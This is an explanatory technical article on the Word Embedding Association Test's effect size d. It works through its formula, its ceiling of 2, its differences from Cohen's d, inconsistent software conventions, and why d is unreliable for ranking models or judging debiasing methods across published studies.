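# Association-Test Effect Sizes as a Basis for Comparing Bias Across Models and Datasets

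## What an association test measures and how its score is used

An embedding association test is a statistical test of whether a language model represents one group of words as closer to one idea than to another, such as male names closer to careers and female names closer to family. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the best-known version, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), as a machine counterpart to a psychological test of people's implicit associations. WEAT yields a p-value and an effect size, written d. Researchers first used d as evidence that text-trained models pick up human stereotypes. Many now also use it to rank models or text collections by how biased they are, which is a more demanding use.

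### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Language models work on numbers, so they represent each word as an embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector) learned from the contexts in which the word occurs. Caliskan and colleagues used ready-made vectors from a method called GloVe, which computes 300 numbers for each word from counts of the other words that appear within a ten-word window. The counts came from about 840 billion words of web text. Words that appear near similar words end up with vectors that point in similar directions.

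The usual measure of how related two words are is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the $i$-th numbers in the two vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. WEAT relies on cosine similarity at every step, though Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*, call it "an imperfect mathematical proxy for semantic similarity".

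### The test on people

The model for WEAT was the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz published in 1998. Participants sort words into categories as fast as they can, with two categories sharing each response key. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share a key with unpleasant ones; in another, the pairings are swapped. People respond faster when the two categories on a key seem to belong together, and the difference in response time between rounds measures the association. With 32 participants, the flowers-and-insects version gave an effect size of 1.35, expressed as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two means (here of log-transformed response times) divided by a standard deviation.

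WEAT keeps this design and puts cosine similarity where the IAT has reaction time.

### WEAT step by step

The researcher chooses four sets of words. Two of them, X and Y, contain the target words being compared and must be the same size. The other two, A and B, contain the attribute words that define the association. In a toy example from Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, X is *he* and *man*, Y is *woman* and *she*, A is *boss* and *architect*, and B is *nurse* and *receptionist*.

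Each target word first gets an association score, its mean similarity to the words in A minus its mean similarity to the words in B:

$$s(w) = \overline{\cos}(w,A) - \overline{\cos}(w,B)$$

The bar marks an average over the words in the set. In the toy case, *he* has similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 with the two words in A, and 0.2 and 0.1 with the two in B, so its score is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. The other scores are 0.3 for *man*, −0.6 for *woman* and −0.3 for *she*.

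Next comes the difference between the two target sets. The mean score in X is 0.4 and the mean in Y is −0.45, so the raw difference is 0.85, still in units of cosine similarity. WEAT then divides this by the standard deviation of the scores over all the target words together:

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{s}_X$ and $\bar{s}_Y$ are the mean scores of the two target sets, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores in the two sets combined. The four scores have a population standard deviation of about 0.444, so d is 0.85 / 0.444, or about 1.92. The sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four, would give 1.66. A positive d means that X leans towards A more than Y does, and swapping X and Y flips the sign. Because d measures only the difference between the target sets, it would be zero if male and female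 names were all closer to career words than to family words by the same margin.

The p-value comes from a permutation test. If the two target sets do not differ in their association with the attributes, it should not matter which words are labelled X and which Y. The test pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recomputes the difference for each split. The p-value is the share of splits that give a larger difference than the real one. The test is one-sided because it counts only differences in the predicted direction. Four words allow six splits, with differences in means of 0.85, 0.25, 0.05, −0.05, −0.25 and −0.85. The real split gives 0.85, and no split gives a larger difference, so p = 0 under the strict formula, or 1/6 if the real split is counted. With eight words in each set, there are 12,870 splits.

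The original paper's text describes permuting the attribute words, but its formula permutes the target words. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) defines the test by the same formula.

### The ten tests of 2017

Caliskan and colleagues ran WEAT on ten combinations of word sets, with lists from published studies of people. Eight of the ten replicate an IAT. The other two use names from a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers. They found that candidates with European-American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview than those with African-American names.

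| Target words (X / Y) | Attribute words (A / B) | Words per target set | Words per attribute set | IAT effect size | WEAT d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 25 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 25 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European-American / African-American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 32 | 25 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| The same, with names from the résumé study | Pleasant / unpleasant | 16 | 25 | – | 1.50 |
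| The same, with a shorter attribute list | Pleasant / unpleasant | 16 | 8 | – | 1.28 |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 8 | 8 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics / arts | Male / female terms | 8 | 8 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science / arts | Male / female terms | 8 | 8 | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental / physical disease | Temporary / permanent | 6 | 7 | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 8 | 8 | 1.42 | 1.21 |

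Every association was in the expected direction, with p-values between 10⁻⁸ and 0.018. This is strong evidence that word vectors acquire these stereotypes from ordinary web text. The effect sizes are harder to interpret, because the largest WEAT d in the table, 1.81 for names and careers, belongs to the test with the smallest effect in people. Caliskan and colleagues warned that the WEAT and human effect sizes are not directly comparable.

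The paper is almost entirely about whether an association exists, but its discussion also proposes running the test on large bodies of text by different demographic groups to "quickly find differences in bias" between them. This requires comparing one effect size, d, with another, and a good deal of later work has made such comparisons.

### From finding a bias to ranking systems

Ono and colleagues list later versions of the test for whole sentences, images, speech and generated video. They also list applications to dozens of languages, two centuries of historical text, clinical notes and legal opinions.

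A typical recent case is *BhashaKritika*, in which Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) generated 540 billion tokens (word pieces) of synthetic text in ten Indian languages for training language models. To check the Hindi text for bias, they trained word vectors on it and ran WEAT with hand-picked lists of 18 to 20 terms. On religion, they found a d of 1.39 in blog-style text and 1.73 in how-to articles, and concluded that the text carries strong Hindu–Muslim stereotypes. They then compared synthetic textbook-style Hindi with its source web documents. The synthetic text scored 1.14 and the web documents 1.43, so they judged the synthetic text less biased. Finally, they replaced some stereotyped passages with counter-stereotypical ones and retrained the vectors. The score fell from 1.34 to 1.29, which they took as a sign that the treatment works and would scale.

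Manoj and colleagues claim that a bias exists, that one text has less of it than another, and that a treatment reduced it. Their figures do not support these three claims equally well. For religion in textbook-style synthetic Hindi before any treatment, they report effect sizes of 1.3, 1.34 and 1.14, presumably from different samples. The highest and lowest differ by 0.20, four times the improvement they credit to the treatment. This variation does not affect the finding that the association exists.

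Some studies use an association test only to detect bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2026 study of language models in recruitment, used WEAT on two embedding models to test whether job advertisements with assertive wording sit closer to male terms than advertisements with caring, cooperative wording do. The study used the result as indirect support for its earlier observations of how chat models behaved, and did not base a ranking on it.

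In *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo compared five embedding models, from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They used a single-word variant of the test, which divides a word's association score by the standard deviation of that word's similarities to all the attribute words. They ran it on 100,000 frequent words and sorted the results by Cohen's conventional thresholds, under which 0.8 or more is large. Google's model had 34,546 words with a large male association, compared with 6,629 for OpenAI's. OpenAI's model had the most words with a large female association, at 20,174. The researchers write that models with larger effect sizes have "more pronounced biases".

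A comparison of this kind can go wrong without anyone noticing. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (Li, Meka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models associate emojis of people at work with good or bad things depending on skin tone, and reported an average d for each model and each pair of tones. The printed averages are all consistent with a design that has a single emoji in each target set. With only two scores, the standard deviation is half the distance between them, so d must be +2 or −2 however far apart the scores are. For example, the entry of −1.415 for the model Llama, averaged over 82 occupations, matches the average of 12 values of +2 and 70 of −2. The table therefore shows how often one skin tone scored higher than another, but not by how much, though the paper presents the figures as effect sizes.

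Research on debiasing, the attempt to remove stereotypes from a model, routinely compares models before and after treatment. *RobustDebias* (2026) treats the average effect size from a sentence-level version of the test as the magnitude of a model's bias, with values nearer zero meaning less bias. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the lowest effect sizes on that test as one of their method's successes.

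Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *FairLangProc*, give enough detail to show how such a ranking is produced. They trained the language model BERT further on nine language tasks, once without debiasing and once with each of eight debiasing methods, and measured the association of mathematics and arts with gender after each run. Without debiasing, d averaged 0.244. With debiasing, the averages were between 0.044 and 0.127, once a stray minus sign in one row is corrected. The authors concluded that the methods generally reduce the association.

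The individual scores behind those averages vary widely. BERT without debiasing scored 0.005 after training on one task and 0.704 after training on another, with the same word lists. One of the methods Pérez-Peralta and colleagues recommend, which makes the model spread its attention more evenly over a sentence, averaged 0.049, partly because a score of −0.762 on one task cancelled positive scores on others. When the signs are ignored, its average distance from zero is 0.247, practically the same as for BERT without debiasing. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and say that firmer conclusions would need repeated runs with different random starting points.

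To detect a bias, a researcher only needs to know whether the two target sets differ within one set of vectors, and the permutation test addresses that without reference to another system. Ranking a system with a d of 1.43 as more biased than one with a d of 1.14 also requires assuming that a unit of d represents the same amount of association in both, even though each raw difference is divided by its own system's standard deviation. Comparing one system before and after treatment requires the same assumption, because retraining can move all the vectors while the word lists stay fixed, which can change both the raw difference and the standard deviation.

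## How the score differs from Cohen's d, and what small and large mean

WEAT d and Cohen's d both divide a difference between two means by a standard deviation. Cohen's d uses the spread within the groups, while WEAT d uses the spread of all the target words together, which includes the distance between the groups. The two values are nearly equal for weak associations, but WEAT d is noticeably smaller for the strong ones that researchers often report from word vectors. When the two target sets are the same size, WEAT d cannot exceed 2.

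### What each score divides by

The spread in Cohen's d is based on each score's distance from the mean of its own group. The R manual page *sd_pooled* describes it as the common deviation of the groups "around each of their respective means". WEAT's denominator instead uses each score's distance from the mean of all the scores.

In Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's toy example, the association scores are 0.5 and 0.3 in X, and −0.6 and −0.3 in Y. The scores are only 0.1 from their own set's mean in X and 0.15 in Y, but they are 0.275 to 0.575 from the overall mean of −0.025, mostly because the two sets are far apart.

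For two sets of equal size, the total variance splits exactly into two parts:

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_w^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta}{2}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the scores together, $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance within the two sets, and $\Delta$ is the raw difference between their means. In the toy example, 0.197 = 0.016 + 0.181, so the group difference accounts for 92% of $\sigma^2$, the variance whose square root WEAT d divides by. For these four scores, WEAT d is 1.92 and Cohen's d is 4.71.

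### The ceiling at 2

Putting the split into the formula for d gives

$$d = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_w^2 + \Delta^2/4}}$$

If the words within each set all have the same score, $\sigma_w$ is zero, the denominator is half the raw difference, and d is exactly 2 (or −2 if Y is more strongly associated with A than X is). Any variation within the sets makes the denominator larger and moves d towards zero.

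Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, prove the same bound by another route. They express every score as a number of standard deviations above or below the overall mean, and show that the sum of any m of n such numbers cannot exceed $\sqrt{m(n-m)}$. When the two sets are the same size, n is 2m and the limit is m, so the mean of X is at most one standard deviation above the overall mean and the mean of Y at most one below. The effect size therefore cannot exceed 2. With sets of unequal size the maximum is higher, for example 2.12 for eight words against four.

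Their lemma also shows that d reaches its maximum of 2 whenever every word in X has one score and every word in Y has another. The discussion after their theorem also requires the scores in Y to be the exact opposite of those in X, but the lemma does not. Scores of 0.30 for every word in X and 0.29 for every word in Y give a d of 2, and so do scores of 0.5 and −0.5.

The WEAT d is simpler to read as a correlation. If we assign 1 to every word in X and 0 to every word in Y, we can correlate these values with the association scores. When the sets are equal in size, the correlation r is exactly half of d. A WEAT d of 1 therefore means a correlation of 0.5, with set membership accounting for a quarter of the variance in the scores. d cannot exceed 2 because r cannot exceed 1.

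Rearranging the formula converts one kind of d into the other:

$$d_{\text{Cohen}} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{1 - d^2/4}} \times \sqrt{\frac{N-2}{N}}$$

N is the total number of target words. The second factor is a small-sample adjustment, needed because Cohen's d usually divides the sum of squared deviations within the groups by N − 2 rather than N. This adjustment is 0.71 for four words, 0.94 for sixteen and 0.98 for fifty. The table omits it, and the last column assumes that the scores in both sets follow bell curves of equal width.

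| WEAT d | Correlation r | Share of variance between the sets | Cohen's d | Chance that a random word from X outscores one from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 1% | 0.20 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 6% | 0.52 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 16% | 0.87 | 73% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 25% | 1.15 | 79% |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 56% | 2.27 | 95% |
| 1.8 | 0.90 | 81% | 4.13 | 99.8% |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 90% | 6.09 | over 99.9% |

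The ceiling compresses high scores. Increasing a WEAT score from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.11 to Cohen's d, whereas increasing it from 1.8 to 1.9 adds almost 2. In synthetic Hindi text, Manoj and colleagues found religion scores of 1.39 for blogs and 1.73 for how-to articles, a difference of about a quarter. When converted to Cohen's d, the scores are about 1.9 and 3.4, a difference of nearly 80%.

Before-and-after comparisons are affected most. Suppose a debiasing method halves the raw difference and leaves the spread within each set unchanged. A model that scored 0.5 now scores 0.26, a drop of about half. A model that scored 1.8 now scores 1.44, a drop of only a fifth, so the same method looks much less effective on the model with the stronger association.

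This compression is only partly a defect. At a WEAT d of 1.8 the two sets hardly overlap, so a higher figure adds little information about how reliably a word's score identifies its set. Converting the scores to Cohen's d also doesn't change how two systems rank on a single test, as long as both are tested on the same number of words. It can change the ranking when researchers average over several tests, as many debiasing studies do. A system that scores 1.9 and 0.5 on two tests averages 1.20, just below the 1.25 of a system that scores 1.3 and 1.2. In Cohen's d, the first averages 3.3 and the second 1.6.

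### One word in each set

If each target set contains a single word, d must be 2 or −2. Li and colleagues' averages for emoji skin tones show this pattern. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) prove the result in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* for one attribute word on each side, but the argument holds for any number of attribute words as long as the two target scores differ.

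Their examples show how uninformative the score can then be. Comparing *door* with *curtain* on the attributes *masculine* and *feminine* gave a raw difference of 0.021, and comparing *dog* with *cat* on *womanly* and *manly* gave 0.001, yet d was 2.0 in both cases. Changing the attribute words could also reverse a result. *Door* came out as more male than *curtain* with *masculine* and *feminine* but more female with *woman* and *man*, at the maximum effect size both times.

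Ethayarajh and colleagues add that these associations are highly statistically significant, with p-values of 0.0. This part of their demonstration is weaker, because two words allow only two splits, and the p-value is zero only because the original formula does not count the real split. May, Wang and colleagues (2019) count it in their version of the test, described in the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, and by their rule the same p-values would be 0.5. Readers could then see from the p-values that the associations are not significant, which they cannot see from the effect size.

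### Which standard deviation the software uses

The denominator of the 2017 formula is labeled only "std-dev", which could mean the population standard deviation, giving a score of 1.92 in the toy example, or the sample standard deviation, giving 1.66.

The sample formula also lowers the ceiling, to

$$2\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N}}$$

When the standard deviation is computed with the sample formula, the highest possible score is 1.41 with one word per target set, 1.73 with two, 1.94 with eight and 1.98 with twenty-five. May and colleagues report, from the replication data for the 2017 paper, that Caliskan and colleagues used this formula, and May and colleagues also use it in their sentence-level test. The highest score in the 2017 table, 1.81 for male and female names with career and family, was therefore close to its limit of 1.94. The population formula would have made it 1.87. A score computed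 with the sample formula has to be multiplied by $\sqrt{N/(N-1)}$, where $N$ is the total number of target words, before the conversion to Cohen's d is applied.

Current packages use different formulas. In R, PsychWordVec's *Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) and Single-Category WEAT* uses the sample formula by default. Its documentation includes a rerun of the 2017 mathematics-and-arts test, which gives 1.055 against the published 1.06. The population formula would give 1.09, so the match supports May and colleagues' account. Users can instead choose the within-group standard deviation, which gives Cohen's d. The developer advises against this because it "may overestimate the effect size", especially with a few words that vary little. The advice makes sense for matching published WEAT scores, but the larger number is an overestimate only if the aim is to measure WEAT d.

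Two Python packages, WEFE and Fair Embedding Engine (*Source code for fee.metrics.weat*), use the population formula because they call NumPy's standard deviation function with its default setting. WEFE's main result is also the summed difference in association scores unless the user asks for the effect size. This sum grows with the number of words. In WEFE's documented example, with male and female terms and words for family and career, the sum is 0.463 and the effect size is 0.451, so a user could easily mistake one for the other.

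The R package sweater appears to compute WEAT d when the target sets are equal in length and Cohen's d when they are not. Chan writes in the package's manual, *Speedy Word Embedding Association Test and Extras Using R*, that it accepts sets of unequal length by adjusting the variance, and that the adjustment works less well for short lists. The expected values in a test file for sweater indicate what the adjustment is. For two lists of fifteen numbers, the expected value is the sample standard deviation of all thirty. For the lists (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 10, 15), it is 3.32, which is the standard deviation within the groups, whereas the standard deviation of all seven numbers is 5.02.

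The name sets can easily become unequal, because models often lack a vector for a rare name. When this happened with African-American names, Caliskan and colleagues deleted the same number of European-American names at random to keep the sets equal. Without that step, someone using the sweater package on the names-and-careers test could see the result jump from 1.81 to around 5 after losing a single name.

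| Software and setting | Standard deviation | d in the four-word example | Ceiling with eight words per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEFE | All words, population | 1.92 | 2 |
| Fair Embedding Engine | All words, population | 1.92 | 2 |
| May and colleagues | All words, sample | 1.66 | 1.94 |
| PsychWordVec, default | All words, sample | 1.66 | 1.94 |
| sweater, equal sets | All words, sample | 1.66 | 1.94 |
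| PsychWordVec, alternative | Within the groups | 4.71 | None |

If a study uses the same software and word lists throughout, the choice between the population and sample formulas multiplies every score by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking. The choice can matter when comparing scores across studies. The gap of 0.06 between 1.81 and 1.87 is larger than the drop of 0.05 that Manoj and colleagues attributed to their treatment of Hindi text. Papers seldom say which formula they use. For example, the formula that Pérez-Peralta and colleagues print for their package gives the denominator only as "std".

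### Small, medium and large

The psychologist Jacob Cohen set conventional values of d for calculating how many participants a study needs. He chose 0.5 as a medium effect, one that a careful observer could see with the naked eye, and placed small (0.2) and large (0.8) equally far below and above it. As examples, he described the difference in height between 15- and 16-year-old girls as small, between 14- and 18-year-olds as medium, and between 13- and 18-year-olds as large. These values were matters of judgement, and he had used 0.25, 0.5 and 1 in an earlier paper. He warned that the meaning of the terms depends on the field and the research method, and recommended his values only when a researcher has no better basis.

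Many researchers used Cohen's benchmarks anyway, and psychologists have criticised the habit for decades. David Funder and Daniel Ozer argued in 2019 that an effect size means little unless it is compared with a familiar effect or its consequences are explained. They proposed treating correlations of 0.1 as small, 0.2 as medium and 0.3 as large, which is closer to what psychological studies find. They thought a correlation of 0.4 or more was probably a gross overestimate.

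Cohen's labels for small, medium and large effects appeared in the first WEAT paper. Caliskan and colleagues list the conventional values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 while describing the human experiment on flowers and insects. Two sentences later, they give their own score of 1.50 for word vectors. Chan tells users of the sweater package that the WEAT effect size "can be interpreted the same way as Cohen's D". Pérez-Peralta and colleagues write that a large effect size in either direction indicates a strong bias. Chuthamsatid and colleagues applied the 0.8 threshold to a single-word score whose denominator differs from those of both Cohen's d and WEAT.

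The two scales differ little at the thresholds. A Cohen's d of 0.8 corresponds to a WEAT d of 0.74, and at 0.5 and 0.2 the difference is less than 0.02. Treating one as the other does, however, lead to errors in later calculations. For example, the package sweater can convert its score to a correlation, but it uses the standard conversion for Cohen's d. For the mathematics-and-arts test, it converts a score of 1.055 to a correlation of 0.491, while the actual correlation between set membership and association score is 0.545.

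The larger problem is that the spread represents different things in the two measures. Cohen's examples compare a difference between groups with the natural variation among people. In WEAT, as Caliskan and colleagues put it, "the 'subjects' in our experiments are words, not people". The sample is at most a few dozen words, each chosen by a researcher.

Researchers also pick typical words. In *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (2021), Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues recommend examples that people can easily sort into their category, and note that unrepresentative ones change the result. In one experiment they cite, the flowers were plants such as nettles and poison ivy, and the insects included butterflies. Their advice is sound for a reaction-time test, because slow sorting would distort the measurement. WEAT reuses the same word lists, but the variation among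 the words is part of its denominator, and a list of typical words usually varies less than a mixed one. The same model can therefore get a higher d when the lists contain more typical words.

This may help to explain why all ten scores in the 2017 table are large by Cohen's standard, with the lowest at 1.06. As correlations, the ten run from 0.55 to 0.93, all in the range that Funder and Ozer would distrust in a study of people. The label "large" applies equally to flowers and insects, to mathematics and the arts, and to names and careers, so it does not help to separate serious associations from harmless ones. A large d can also come from a small difference in cosine similarity, such as the raw difference of 0.0248 behind the 1.055 in the mathematics-and-arts test. Whether 0.0248 is much depends on the vectors, and the label does not reflect that. A fixed threshold also does not account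 for the length of the word lists, which affects how large a score chance alone can produce.

### Comparison with tests on people

The table below lists the eight tests from 2017 that have a human counterpart, to show whether stereotypes with larger effects in people also have larger scores in word vectors. The last column gives each WEAT score converted to Cohen's d, accounting for the small-sample adjustment and the sample formula.

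| Test | People tested | Human effect size | WEAT d | WEAT score as Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments / weapons, pleasantness | 32 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 2.39 |
| Science / arts, gender | 91 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.56 |
| Young / old people's names, pleasantness | 43,000 | 1.42 | 1.21 | 1.50 |
| Flowers / insects, pleasantness | 32 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 2.27 |
| European-American / African-American names, pleasantness | 26 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.99 |
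| Mental / physical disease, permanence | 135 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.90 |
| Mathematics / arts, gender | 28,000 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| Male / female names, career and family | 39,000 | 0.72 | 1.81 | 4.92 |

The correlation between the human effect sizes and WEAT d is −0.14, but eight points are too few to confirm or rule out a link. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.63, which is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. Leaving out the names-and-careers test changes the correlation to 0.53. Keeping that test but using the converted scores changes it to −0.41, because the conversion moves that test even further from the rest.

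The human figures also vary in precision. Three come from samples of 26 or 32 people, where the margin of error is probably several tenths, and three come from web surveys with tens of thousands of visitors. Psychologists have also disputed what a score of zero on the IAT means. Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that the point of no racial preference lies about half a standard deviation above the test's zero. Greenwald and colleagues defend the usual zero with an analysis of 36 studies and 9,808 respondents, which estimated the offset at −0.005 on the IAT's own scale (confidence interval −0.048 to 0.038). If only some tests needed a correction of half a standard deviation, the order of the human column would change.

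That scale, known as the D measure, resembles WEAT d more closely than Cohen's d does. Its numerator is mainly the difference in response time between the two combined sorting tasks. Under the scoring rule that Greenwald and others published in 2003, its denominator is the standard deviation of a person's response times across both tasks, so D also has a maximum of about 2. But D describes one person, while the human effect sizes in the table describe a whole sample. Greenwald and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.50 between two sittings of the test across 58 studies. They consider that adequate for comparing groups but too low for judging an individual from a single test.

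Bhatia and Walasek (2023) provide better evidence that embeddings track human attitudes, without relying on eight effect sizes. They combined representations learned from language with word ratings collected in the laboratory to predict people's implicit attitudes towards a wide range of concepts. Their predictions correlated with the measured attitudes substantially better than those of existing methods. The predictions also matched implicit attitudes better than explicit ones, which people report openly, and captured variation in implicit attitudes that explicit attitudes largely left unexplained.

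The 2017 paper also compares word vectors with facts instead of attitudes. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupations by how strongly their vectors lean towards female terms, and the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. For names that both sexes use, the correlation with census figures was 0.84.

Both results are evidence that embedding associations are more than noise. However, they concern how well language-based scores order many concepts or words, and neither uses WEAT d. Bhatia and Walasek also needed human ratings to reach their accuracy. A model can rank occupations almost correctly from most male to most female and still have a WEAT d that changes with the word lists or the formula for the standard deviation. Such correlations would stay the same if every score in one model were twice as large as in another, so they cannot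 show that a d of 1.5 means the same strength of association in both.

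## How dividing by the spread of the words affects comparisons

WEAT d rises when the two target sets move apart, and also when the words within each set become more alike. Either change can determine which of two systems ranks as more biased.

### A ranking that depends on the division

Two invented models, P and Q, are tested with the same word lists. For the last row of the table, we assume that the scores in both sets follow bell curves of equal width.

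| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation of all scores | 0.0125 | 0.16 |
| WEAT d | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| Standard deviation within the sets | 0.0075 | 0.125 |
| Chance that a random word from X outscores one from Y | 97% | 87% |

The target sets are ten times as far apart in Q as in P, so Q is more biased by raw difference. But the scores in Q are also almost thirteen times as spread out, which makes P more biased by effect size. Both rankings are calculated correctly, since the gap in cosine similarity is larger in Q, but a word's score better predicts which set the word belongs to in P.

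Comparisons before and after debiasing have the same problem. If a treatment shrinks every association score in Q to a tenth of its size, the raw difference falls from 0.20 to 0.02, but the standard deviation falls by the same factor, so d stays at 1.25. Another treatment might leave the raw difference unchanged and halve the variation within each set, which would raise d to 1.70. The drop from 1.34 to 1.29 that Manoj and colleagues credited to their treatment of Hindi text could come from a 4% wider spread with no change in the raw difference.

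The denominator is also smaller than the variation in the underlying similarities, because WEAT averages over the attribute words before it measures the spread. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak illustrate this with simulated data that contain no real association, drawing individual cosine values with a standard deviation of 0.08 for eight words in each of the four sets. Averaging over eight attribute words per side halves the expected standard deviation to 0.04. One of their samples had a d of 1.27, although the mean scores of the two target sets differed by only about 0.05. With 25 attribute words per side, the expected standard deviation would be about 0.023, so the same raw difference would give a larger d. The effect is weaker on real vectors, because real words also differ in their true associations, and averaging does not remove those differences.

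### Two requirements for a bias score

Schröder and colleagues formally define the requirements a score must meet to be used for comparing models. They start from a strict definition of bias, under which a word that should be neutral is biased if it is more similar to one attribute group than to another, and a set of words is biased if at least one word in it is.

They then define two properties:

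- **Magnitude-comparability:** for a fixed number of target words, the highest and lowest values the score can reach are the same whatever the attribute words are.
- **Trustworthiness:** the score takes its "no bias" value if, and only if, every target word is equally similar to all the attribute groups.

The association score of a single word is trustworthy but not magnitude-comparable. It is trustworthy by construction, because the difference between two mean similarities is zero exactly when the two are equal. To see why it is not comparable, scale every attribute vector to length 1 and call the averages of the two attribute sets $\hat{a}$ and $\hat{b}$. The association score is then

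$$s(w) = \cos(w,\ \hat{a}-\hat{b}) \times \lVert \hat{a}-\hat{b} \rVert$$

The first factor is a cosine that measures how closely the word's vector points along the line from B to A. The second is the distance between the two averages, which is the same for every target word. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, this distance is the highest score any word can get. In a model that places male and female terms close together, every word therefore gets a small gender score.

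WEAT d is magnitude-comparable, because its limits are 2 and −2 whatever the attribute words are. But it is not trustworthy, because it can be zero even when every target word leans strongly towards one gender. This happens if X contains *engineer* with a score of 0.4 and *nurse* with −0.4, and Y contains *pilot* with 0.4 and *secretary* with −0.4, since both sets then average zero.

Schröder and colleagues call magnitude-comparability "a necessary condition" for comparing models, but it is not a sufficient one. Although it guarantees that the scale has the same ends in every vector space, equal values between those ends can still represent different associations.

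When each set contains one word, d is always 2 or −2, so the score fully meets the definition but gives no information about magnitude. The proof that d can reach its limits in any space also assumes that the target vectors can point in any direction, but the words in a trained model have fixed positions.

Trustworthiness is a stricter requirement than most comparisons need. Two average similarities in a real model are almost never exactly equal, so nearly every set of words counts as biased under the definition. WEAT also measures only whether X and Y differ, and in the four-word example they do not. The failure matters when someone treats a d near zero as evidence that a model has no gender associations.

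### What the division removes

The distance between the attribute averages also affects the raw difference. *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, in the documentation for Responsibly, a Python toolkit for auditing bias, derives this for unit-length word vectors. The raw difference is then the inner product of two vectors, one from the average of Y to the average of X and one from the average of B to the average of A. It therefore depends on how far apart the target averages are, how far apart the attribute averages are, and how closely the two vectors align.

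Every association score contains the attribute distance as a factor, so dividing by the standard deviation removes it, which is an advantage of d over the raw difference. But the division also makes d depend on how much the chosen target words vary, which has nothing to do with the attribute distance. If a researcher instead divided by the attribute distance alone, and that distance were 0.1 in model P and 1 in model Q, both models would score 0.20. The raw difference, d, and this third measure would then support three different conclusions from the same measurements.

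Schröder and colleagues used 25 pairs of gender words, such as *man* and *woman*, to measure the attribute distance in ten language models, all released by 2020.

| Model | Reported distance between the attribute averages |
|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.198 |
| RoBERTa (base) | 0.235 |
| DistilBERT | 0.433 |
| ELECTRA (base generator) | 0.518 |
| BERT (base) | 0.568 |
| GPT | 0.728 |
| GPT-2 | 0.842 |
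| BERT (large) | 1.123 |
| ALBERT | 1.123 |
| XLNet | 5.206 |

They conclude that researchers cannot compare the sizes of single-word scores across models. This follows from the formula, but the figures don't reliably show how much it matters. The average of vectors of length 1 has length at most 1, so two such averages can be at most 2 apart. The value for XLNet is therefore impossible under the definition in the proof, and probably comes from vectors that were not scaled to length 1.

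Other rows may have the same fault. If GPT-2's distance of 0.842 came from unit-length vectors, the average cosine similarity within the gender pairs could be at most about 0.65. But Ono and colleagues found an average of 0.997 between randomly sampled GPT-2 vectors, and paired words should be at least as similar as random ones. The two studies may have extracted their vectors differently, so this is only a rough check. Without XLNet, the largest distance in the table is still 5.7 times the smallest, but some of that range may come from the vectors' lengths rather than the angles between them.

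### A lean that both sets share

Because d measures only the difference between the target sets, it misses any lean they share. A model in which all occupations are closer to male terms than to female terms can score the same as one in which they are balanced overall. Using the raw difference does not help, because the subtraction removes the shared lean.

*Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2022), an earlier draft of the 2024 work, distinguishes these two kinds of bias using terms from de Vassimon Manela and colleagues. A set of words has a skew if the words lean towards one group on average, and it contains a stereotype if some of them lean differently from others. Schröder and colleagues prove that d can be zero even when there is a skew. It responds to a stereotype, provided the researcher has divided the words into X and Y in the same way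 the model separates them.

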